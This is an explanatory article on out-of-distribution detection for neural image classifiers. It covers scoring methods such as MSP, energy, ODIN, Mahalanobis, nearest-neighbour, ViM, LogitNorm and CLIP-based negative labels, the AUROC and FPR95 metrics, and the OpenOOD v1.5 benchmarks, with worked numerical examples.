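# Out-of-distribution detection for neural classifiers: leave-out ensembles and activation shaping

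## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it tested?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. A neural classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. An OOD detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold, then either accepts the classifier's prediction or flags the input, typically for a person to review. Most of the research concerns images, though the same problem arises with text and speech.

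Suppose a user shows a car to a classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a widely used benchmark for the field, gives a similar example. Because of its last two steps, the classifier will return "cat", "dog" or "horse", quite possibly with a high probability.

### Why a classifier always names a known class

A network passes an image through many layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The last list before the output holds the penultimate activations. In ResNet-50, an image network common in these tests, it has 2,048 entries, and each entry measures roughly how strongly some visual feature is present. The final layer takes weighted sums of the activations, one sum per class. These sums are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns logits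 into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every exponential is positive and the denominator is their sum, so the K probabilities always add up to one, leaving no probability for "something else". At least one known class must receive a probability of 1/K or more, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. If the car activates none of the animal features strongly, all three logits are low. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the class with the highest logit can still receive a much higher probability than the other two.

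The exponential makes this worse by turning a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input resembles the classifier's training data and belongs to one of its classes. In semantic shift, a test input shows something outside those classes, such as a car given to a classifier trained only on animals. In covariate shift, the input shows a known class in an unfamiliar way, such as a blurred photo or a drawing of a dog.

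In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) use probabilities to distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. Let X be the input and C its class. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(C | X) stays the same. For example, drawings may appear among the photographs, but a drawing of a dog still counts as a dog. Under semantic shift, P(C | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. This is an idealisation, since new classes nearly always bring new-looking images with them. Wang and colleagues note that both shifts occur in a standard test where a classifier trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) has to reject pictures from a separate collection of places, so a good result could come from detecting either.

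Zhang and colleagues offer a stricter definition, having found none in earlier work. One distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any fraction δ below 1, some region of input–label pairs contains more than δ of the first distribution's probability and a vanishing amount of the reference's. Roughly, this means the two distributions do not overlap. For image classification, Zhang and colleagues count an image as OOD if its true class is missing from the classifier's list. A blurry photo or pencil sketch of a dog is therefore not OOD for a classifier with a dog class, although the formal definition, taken literally, would make the sketch OOD if the classifier was trained only on photographs. Related work on open-set recognition pursues the same goal, usually by splitting the classes of a single data set into known and unknown ones.

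### Two detection scores

A detector needs a score S(x) and a threshold τ. A high score usually means the input is familiar, so the detector accepts x as ID when S(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. An engineer can set τ without OOD examples by choosing the value that accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the obvious score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class:

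MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

The MSP can still detect OOD inputs that get high confidence, because detection only requires that they score lower than ID inputs. A score of 91% on noise can be low if real digits usually get 99%. In the noise experiment, the MSP ranked a random real digit above a random noise image about 90% of the time.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing it with the energy score:

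Energy score(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

They define the energy with a minus sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy, and use the negative energy as the score. The sum inside the logarithm is the softmax denominator, which the MSP divides out. Two invented logit vectors for the cat–dog–horse classifier show the effect.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax probabilities | MSP | Energy score |
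|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 7, 9, 2 | 0.119, 0.880, 0.001 | 0.880 | 9.13 |
| Car | 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 0.965 | 4.04 |

For the dog, exp(7) + exp(9) + exp(2) is about 9,207, so the MSP is exp(9)/9,207 = 0.880 and the energy score is log 9,207 = 9.13. For the car, the sum is only 56.6, so the energy score is log 56.6 = 4.04. The car still has a higher MSP than the dog, because its "dog" logit is far above its other logits, whereas the real dog looks a little like a cat. A threshold of 6 on the energy score accepts the dog and rejects the car, which no threshold on the MSP can do.

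The log of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. For the dog, this is 9 − 9.13 = −0.13, and exp(−0.13) = 0.88, the MSP. So the MSP measures how far the winning class leads the others, regardless of the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 but leaves the MSP unchanged. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs. One CIFAR-10 image and one picture of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

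The MSP can also work better than the energy score. For example, an abstract texture with logits (8, 8, 8) has an MSP of 0.33, the lowest possible with three classes, but its energy score of 9.10 is almost the same as the dog's. Which score works better depends on whether OOD inputs lower all the logits in a given network or leave them high and similar to one another.

Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that training should raise the energy score of familiar inputs, because it pushes up the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum. They also describe the energy score as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which is a stronger claim than the training procedure supports. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to all of an image's logits would change the energy score by that amount without changing the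 loss. The loss therefore doesn't force the overall level of the logits to track how common an image is, though that level often does track familiarity in practice. Wang and colleagues found that the feature vector feeding the last layer tends to be longer for ID images than for OOD ones, and they suggest this is why the energy score does well.

### Measuring a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If OOD inputs are rare, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. Most papers use two other measures.

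The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is usually the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

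A hypothetical test uses 20 animal photographs and 5 pictures of vehicles. Ten of the animals score 9, nine score 6 and one scores 3. The vehicles score 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2.

There are 20 × 5 = 100 animal–vehicle pairs. Ten animals outscore both the vehicle at 8 and the one at 7, nineteen outscore both the one at 5 and the one at 4, and all twenty outscore the one at 2. That makes 10 + 10 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 78 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 78%. (A tie would count as half a pair, according to *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced one of the test sets described below.) For FPR95, a threshold of 6 accepts 19 of the 20 animals (95%). It also accepts two of the five vehicles, those at 8 and 7, so the FPR95 is 40%.

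Papers disagree about which inputs to call "positive", and this can change what FPR95 means. Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, who train several classifiers that each treat some known classes as unknown, count ID inputs as positive. So do Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, whose method ASH alters a finished network's activations at test time. For both, a false positive is an OOD input that slips through. (Vyas and colleagues print the true positive rate as TP/(TP+TN), where the last term should be FN, but their verbal definition is the usual one.)

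Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, much as a medical test is positive when it finds a disease. A false positive is then an ID input that the detector wrongly flags, and the 95% refers to OOD inputs caught. In the same 25 pictures, catching at least 95% of the five vehicles means catching all five, so the detector must flag everything that scores 8 or less. That includes ten of the twenty animals, so this FPR95 is 50% instead of 40%. If the highest-scoring vehicle scored 10 instead of 8, the detector would have to flag every animal to catch it, and this FPR95 would rise to 100% while the usual one stayed at 40%.

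The AUROC is the same whichever class is labeled positive, as long as the sign of the score is reversed when the labels are swapped. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the probability that S exceeds E equals the probability that −E exceeds −S.

Later benchmarks have not settled on one definition of FPR95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, follows OpenOOD in treating OOD inputs as positive, yet takes its FPR at the point where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) calls its threshold "ID-anchored", which makes its definition clear. Readers can compare AUROCs across papers that share a test set, but FPR95 values are comparable only if the papers also define the metric the same way.

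The two measures can also show different amounts of improvement for the same change. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against six OOD sets, with ID inputs as positive. Switching from MSP to the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on the Textures set it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The energy score helped considerably at the threshold used for FPR95 but little at other thresholds.

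Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%, as usually defined. It catches 60 of the OOD inputs and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900, so about one in nine flagged inputs is OOD. Many papers therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the mix of inputs.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 test sets

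Any data set whose classes differ from those in the ID data can serve as OOD data, and for years researchers picked their own. Vyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and tested on cropped or resized images from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, as well as on synthetic noise. Djurisic and colleagues used six OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the sets used across more than 100 papers. This inconsistency makes published results hard to compare, so OpenOOD v1.5 specifies which sets to use.

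Out-of-distribution detection has four standard benchmarks, each named after its in-distribution (ID) data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 × 32 pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, and each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million full-sized training images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computing power.

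| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Validation outliers | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Part of OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
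| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Part of OpenImage-O | None |

Near-OOD sets are harder to detect than far-OOD sets, but the benchmark uses two different criteria to separate them. For CIFAR, the criterion is content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD because they show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while the far-OOD sets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenery. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same parent collection, so a detector can hardly tell them apart by image quality and has to respond to what the pictures show.

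ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that kind of judgement, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The near sets, which were harder for those detectors, are SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other categories of the full ImageNet collection) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images). The far sets are iNaturalist (photographs of living species), Textures and OpenImage-O. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet is therefore partly a product of how the sets were sorted, and a new method with different weaknesses might not perform poorly on the same sets.

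Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the share of activations to remove, and some learn from examples of outliers during training. Earlier authors often chose settings using the same OOD images on which they reported results. To prevent such leakage, OpenOOD v1.5 uses training outliers and validation outliers (the OOD images for choosing settings) that share no classes with the OOD test images. Otherwise the task becomes ordinary classification, with "outlier" as one more class that the network has already seen. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers did share classes with the test outliers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

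The training outliers for CIFAR come from the 800 ImageNet classes that do not appear in Tiny ImageNet. Removing 203 classes that resembled CIFAR classes left 597, which make up TIN-597. No training outliers are supplied for ImageNet-1K, because it is hard to find images that do not overlap with the test sets. Images containing objects from known classes were also removed from the test sets, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

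The rule separates validation and test outliers by class but not by source. For CIFAR, the validation outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet. A setting that happens to suit Tiny ImageNet's cropping and resolution will therefore also suit that test set, even though the two share no classes. This leaks much less information about the test than the old practice did, but an engineer facing unforeseen inputs would not have even that help.

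Researchers still use the benchmark. Genç et al. (2026) used it in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) keeps its near and far sets but adds a group of "extreme" ones, on the grounds that some detectors do poorly on images that should be the easiest. The benchmark's results are also reproducible. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reimplemented six of its methods on ResNet-50, and four came within 0.02 points of the published near-OOD AUROC. The gaps were larger on the far sets, up to 1.3 points for most methods, which the paper attributes to the make-up of those sets.

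### Accepting altered images of known classes

The standard benchmarks contain ordinary ID images and images of new classes. They leave out altered images of known classes, such as a blurred dog, so a detector could do well by flagging anything that looks unusual. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued that this rewards the wrong behaviour, since machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training images. Their test data has four groups: ordinary ID images, covariate-shifted ID images, near-OOD and far-OOD. The detector should accept the first two and flag the others.

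In one benchmark, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single regional image bank. The covariate-shifted group contains chest X-rays from other hospitals and machines, which a useful system has to handle. The near-OOD group contains CT scans and X-rays of hand bones. A detector that reacts to the style of a particular scanner would wrongly reject chest X-rays from other hospitals.

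OpenOOD v1.5 applies the full-spectrum setting to its two ImageNet benchmarks. It keeps the OOD sets and adds three variants of ImageNet to the ID side. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity, and the benchmark samples 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 of the classes. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of photographs of the same 1,000 classes, selected in a slightly different way. Most detectors lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC under this setting, so they respond to style as well as content.

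Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept all such images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) recounts that the first work to bring covariate shift into OOD detection counted every altered image as OOD, and that Yang and colleagues later counted them all as ID. Under a third position, failure detection, the detector should accept an altered image only if the classifier gets it right. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 76% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly but only 54% of the full-spectrum ID pool, so a perfect full-spectrum detector would accept many images that the classifier gets wrong. This follows from the label-based definition, which depends only on whether an image's true class is one of the classifier's classes. A user who mainly wants to avoid mistakes may care more about whether the prediction is correct.

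## What are the main families of methods, and what does each assume?

Methods for OOD detection differ in what they alter and in what data they need. Post-hoc methods compute a score from a trained classifier's logits or penultimate activations, sometimes using stored training features. Other methods train the classifier differently, and some add a second model. All of them assume something about how unfamiliar inputs behave that ID data alone cannot confirm. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) ran 16 post-hoc scores on five combinations of network and ID data, and scores that led in one setting often fell behind in another.

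### Scores from the classifier's output

The MSP and the energy score assume that an unfamiliar input makes the classifier less sure, either by shrinking the top logit's lead or by lowering the logits overall. Averaging the probabilities of several ordinary classifiers makes much the same assumption. It fails when an unfamiliar input happens to produce a high logit for a known class. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a crab that a classifier confidently labels "clapping", although the classifier's training images have nothing to do with crabs.

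*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which keeps this assumption and has two steps that are meant to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores.

The first step divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is 1 during training, and ODIN raises it to as much as 1,000 at test time. The dog and the car from the earlier example have logits (7, 9, 2) and (0, 4, 0). At T = 1, the car has the higher top probability. At T = 1,000, all the probabilities are close to one third, but the dog's top probability is 0.33433 and the car's is 0.33422. The two are now in the right order, and the small gap is enough because detection depends only on the ranking.

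Liang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation. For a large T, the top probability rises with U₁ − U₂/(2T), where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others and U₂ is the average squared gap. The dog's gaps are 2 and 7, so U₁ is 4.5 and U₂ is 26.5. The car's gaps are both 4, so U₁ is 4 and U₂ is 16. ID images tend to have a larger U₁, which raises their score. Their gaps also tend to be uneven, because a dog looks more like a cat than a lorry, and uneven gaps raise U₂ and lower the score. A large T makes the U₂ term negligible, and increasing T beyond about 100 changes little.

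The second step nudges the image before the classifier sees it. Let S(x; T) be the top probability at temperature T. ODIN computes

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ log S measures how fast log S changes as each pixel value increases. ODIN uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel value by the same small amount ε (0.0012 in one CIFAR-10 experiment) in the direction that raises S. This reverses the usual adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes that lower the probability of the right class. ODIN then runs the modified image x̃ through the classifier and compares its top probability with the threshold.

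Every image gains from the nudge, so it can help only if ID images gain more. To first order,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where the last factor adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gain is therefore proportional to the size of the gradient. In a DenseNet (an image network) trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that ID images tended to have larger gradients than images from most OOD sets, even when the two had the same score to begin with. This is a measured regularity, and nothing in the derivation guarantees it for another network or another OOD set. A large ε also spoils the approximation, and detection gets worse. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally contributes more than the nudge.

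On that DenseNet, ODIN cut the FPR95 for cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%. It helped much less when the OOD images came from the same source as the training data and only their classes were new. Liang and colleagues tested this by training a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treating the other 20 as OOD. ODIN lowered the FPR95 on those 20 classes only from 84.1% to 81.1%, while it lowered the same network's FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet from 72.9% to 22.7%.

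Even the good results should be given less weight, because Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each OOD set using 1,000 images from that set, which OpenOOD v1.5 does not allow. They do report that the choice of tuning images hardly matters. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for ε so that it needs no OOD data.

Activation shaping, used by ReAct and ASH, is an output-score method. It alters the penultimate-layer activations and recomputes the logits, and it assumes that this separates ID from OOD scores more clearly.

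### Distances between features

Distance methods use the penultimate activations instead of the logits because the logits discard information. A network with ten classes might reduce 2,048 activations to ten logits, so two images with very different activations can have the same logits. Distance methods assume that unfamiliar inputs produce activations far from those of the training data.

"Far" needs a definition. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance. With h(x) for the feature vector, μ_c for the average feature vector of class c and Σ for a covariance matrix that all classes share, the score is

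M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the features of a class have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. A point 2 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis, which is ordinary, and 16 if it lies along the second, which is very unusual.

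The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that if it held, the class probabilities would have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But features with other distributions can also feed a good softmax classifier, so a good classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the features of each class for normality, and every class failed. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject normality because of small deviations, so the failures alone don't show that the score is bad.

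On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 9.2% for the Mahalanobis score on house numbers and 83.5% on Places365, a set of scenes. The MSP did better on those scenes, at 62.5%. Lee and colleagues' main results also depend on two additions to the Mahalanobis score, an ODIN-style input perturbation and a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, much worse than ODIN's 13.5%. Using both additions lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 to 3.6%.

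The Mahalanobis score's errors may come partly from the length of the feature vectors. In Yang, Kim and Bahk's comparison, the score had an average AUROC of 74.5% over the five settings, while a variant that first scales every feature vector to length 1 reached 83.6%.

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian clouds altogether. Their nearest-neighbour score scales each feature vector to length 1, giving z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and finds the k-th closest training image:

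S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature vector of that image, and k was 50 for CIFAR-10. The method has to keep the training features for comparison, but fast search software makes this practical. Its average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis and 38.0% for the energy score on the same network, but the energy score did better on Places365 (42.8% against 47.8%). The method depends heavily on how the network arranges its features. Its average FPR95 fell to 11.1% with a network trained by a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

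Yang, Kim and Bahk report that the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 81.5% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 but only 44.8%, worse than guessing, on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They attribute the failure to hubness, in which a few points in a high-dimensional space become the nearest neighbours of a great many others, so that OOD inputs look close to the training data. Sun and colleagues had reported success with vision transformers, so the architecture may not fully explain the failure. Yang, Kim and Bahk calibrated on only about 13 training images per class for ImageNet, and if the nearest-neighbour score searched only those images, the sparse coverage probably hurt its performance.

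ViM combines features with logits. Wang, Li and colleagues assume that ID features lie close to a flat subspace P with far fewer dimensions than the full feature space. They find P from the directions in which the training features vary most, after shifting the origin so that the last layer needs no bias term. The residual r(x) is whatever part of the feature vector sticks out of P. ViM turns its length into an extra "virtual" logit for an imaginary OOD class:

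z₀ = α‖r(x)‖

ViM(x) = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σᵢ exp(zᵢ))

The constant α is the average top logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones. A high ViM score means the input is probably OOD. If the dog image with logits (7, 9, 2) has a virtual logit of 8, its score is 2,981/(2,981 + 9,207) = 0.24. Another image with the same three logits but a virtual logit of 12 scores 0.95, even though the two images have the same MSP and energy score.

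The ViM score ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r(x)‖ − log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), the scaled residual minus the energy score, because one is an increasing function of the other. ViM is thus the energy score with a penalty for leaving the subspace. On BiT, a large image network trained on ImageNet, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD sets, compared with 86.6% for the best alternative.

The penalty can also make detection worse. *Activation Matters* (Zhang, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an ImageNet-fine-tuned image encoder from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. On that encoder, ViM had an average FPR95 of 50.2%, compared with 39.9% for the plain energy score. Either the ID features didn't stay near a flat subspace or the OOD features did, and in both cases the residual adds noise to the energy score.

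### Changing the training without outlier data

If a finished network gives poor scores, another option is to train a new one. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces LogitNorm, which changes only the loss. The standard loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. For a training image with logits (2, 1, 0) whose correct class is the first, p_y is 0.67. Tripling the logits to (6, 3, 0) raises p_y to 0.95 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.05, although the classifier has learned nothing new about the image. Training therefore keeps increasing the length of the logit vector, ‖z‖, after the predictions are already right. Wei and colleagues found that the average length also grew for OOD images during training, which makes the network overconfident about them too.

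LogitNorm removes this shortcut by dividing the logits by their length inside the loss:

Loss = −log [ exp(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/(τ‖z‖)) ]

With LogitNorm, the vector inside the softmax always has length 1/τ during training, which is 25 for the CIFAR-10 setting of τ = 0.04. Making the logit vector longer therefore doesn't lower the loss, so the network has to improve the vector's direction. At test time, the detector computes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from the raw logits. In one example, an ID image and an OOD image both had an MSP of 1.0 after standard training. After training with LogitNorm, the ID image had an MSP of 0.66 and the OOD image had an MSP of 0.14.

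The method assumes that growing logits hide the difference between ID and OOD inputs. This seems largely right for CIFAR-10, where the FPR95 on house numbers fell from 50.3% to 8.0% and the average over six OOD sets fell from 49.5% to 15.7%. Wei and colleagues chose τ using random noise as validation data, not real outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, though, the FPR95 on Places365 fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. Removing the logits' excess length can't help if the logits of a street scene point in much the same direction as those of a known class.

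Rotation prediction adds a task instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, attached a second output layer to the penultimate activations and trained it to recognise whether an image had been turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Nobody has to label anything, since the software does the turning. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus

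L_rot(x) = Σᵣ −log p_rot(r | x turned by r)

At test time the detector turns the image all four ways and measures how badly the network guesses the angles. The assumption is that a network can tell which way up a familiar object is and struggles with an unfamiliar one. The final score combines the rotation loss with a measure of how far the class probabilities are from uniform. (The formula as printed adds the two, which can't be quite right: a high rotation loss points to an OOD input, and probabilities far from uniform point to an ID one. One of the terms needs its sign reversed.)

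With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the average AUROC over eight OOD sets rose from 91.4% for the MSP to 96.2%. Among the real-image sets, Textures gained the most, from 87.9% to 97.4%, which makes sense because textures such as gravel have no natural upright orientation. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, from 87.2% to 90.9%, and its FPR95 hardly changed (45.9% to 44.9%). CIFAR-100 contains many objects, such as buses and cattle, whose upright orientation a network can identify even if it wasn't trained on those classes.

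Outlier exposure trains on real outlier images. Leave-out ensembles also change the training, but each member uses some of the known classes as outliers instead. This assumes that unknown inputs will differ from the known classes in ways similar to how the left-out classes differ from the rest.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A more direct approach models the training images themselves. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over whole images, and a detector can reject any image whose density is low. This assumes that the model will assign low density to images unlike those it was trained on.

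Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low likelihood often fails. They trained Glow, a model that can compute the density of an image exactly, on CIFAR-10, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, while images of house numbers, which the model was not trained on, averaged 2.389. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other common types of generative model behaved in the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

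A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density is highest at the origin, but random draws almost always land about 55 units away. An input of all zeros would therefore have a higher density than any draw without resembling a typical one. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues accounted for the gap using the means and variances of the two image sets and the curvature of the model's density. Their experiments are evidence against using raw likelihood as a detection score, but they don't show whether some other quantity from a generative model would work better.

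### Comparing images with words

All the detectors so far learn what is familiar from ID images. Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without training on the ID data. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector v with the text vectors tᵢ of the class names and choosing the closest.

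A softmax over the class names would still leave no room for "something else". NegLabel, an earlier method that Zhang, Varma and colleagues build on, makes room by adding thousands of "negative" labels, which are dictionary words whose text vectors lie far from those of the known classes. The score is the share of probability that goes to the known classes:

S(x) = Σᵢ exp(v·tᵢ/τ) / [ Σᵢ exp(v·tᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(v·nⱼ/τ) ]

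The nⱼ are the vectors of the negative labels, and τ is 0.01. Suppose a photograph of a car has a similarity of 0.20 with "dog" and 0.28 with "car", and that the other labels have a negligible effect on the score. If "car" is among the negative labels, the score is exp(20)/(exp(20) + exp(28)), or about 0.0003, and the detector rejects the image. If the closest negative label has a similarity of 0.18 instead, the score is 0.88. The method assumes that some negative label fits the unfamiliar image better than any known class does.

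Many of NegLabel's words match OOD images no better than they match ID images, and these words slightly harm detection. Zhang, Varma and colleagues therefore developed TANL, which chooses the words during testing.

1. It keeps two queues of up to 300 recent test images, one with confident ID decisions and one with confident OOD decisions. At the start, the text vectors of the class names fill the first queue and noise images fill the second.
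2. For each word in a large vocabulary, it computes the average probability that the images in each queue give to that word. This average is the word's "activation".
3. It keeps the 1,000 words whose activation on the OOD queue most exceeds their activation on the ID queue, with a small extra weight for the current batch.
4. It computes S(x) with only the top word, then with the top two, and so on up to all 1,000, and averages the results. The most active words appear in nearly every term and so count the most.

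The selected words often fit the images. They include "polka dot" and "grating" for the Textures set, and "western poison oak" for the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist. With ImageNet as the ID data, the method's average FPR95 over four OOD sets was 9.8%, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel and 17.5% for CSP, the best earlier training-free method.

CSP uses a fixed list of words, while TANL learns from the unlabelled test images as they arrive. TANL's advantage depends on ID and OOD images arriving mixed together. Its FPR95 was 16.5% when all the ID images came first and 16.7% when all the OOD images came first, barely better than CSP. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet, TANL's FPR95 was still 60.1%. The underlying CLIP classifier is also less accurate, classifying 66.8% of ImageNet images correctly against 76% for a standard ResNet-50. The word list also has to include terms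 that fit the test images. Zhang, Varma and colleagues identify medical images as a weakness, because an everyday vocabulary lacks the terms and CLIP handles the images poorly. With chest X-rays as the ID data, TANL accepted 39% of CT scans as ID.

Pretraining on web data also changes what "unfamiliar" means. A ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K has never seen a labelled example of an OOD class, whereas CLIP has almost certainly seen captioned pictures of poison oak and polka dots, which are OOD only because they aren't on the list of known classes. The detector then has to decide whether some other word fits the image better, which is close to ordinary classification with a very long list of extra classes. This works well when the unexpected inputs are things the web has pictures of. However, a low FPR95 from CLIP is weak evidence that it can detect inputs that are new to the pretrained model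 as well, and it is not evidence that a classifier trained only on its known classes could do the same.

### Assumptions and failures side by side

| Method | What it changes or adds | Data it needs | What it assumes about OOD inputs | A case where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy score | Nothing | A finished classifier | They lower the top logit's lead or the logits overall | A crab confidently labelled "clapping" |
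| ODIN | Temperature and a nudge at test time | Validation outliers, in the original version | They have smaller logit gaps and smaller gradients | New classes from the same collection (CIFAR-100 split 80/20) |
| Activation shaping | Penultimate activations at test time | A finished classifier, plus data for choosing settings | Altering activations affects their scores differently | A vision transformer, on which Yang, Kim and Bahk found ASH near chance |
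| Mahalanobis | A distance to class means | ID training features; validation samples for layer weights | They lie outside Gaussian class clouds | Scenes, for a CIFAR-10 classifier |
| Nearest neighbour | A distance to stored features | ID training features | They have no close neighbours in the training data | One vision transformer trained on ImageNet |
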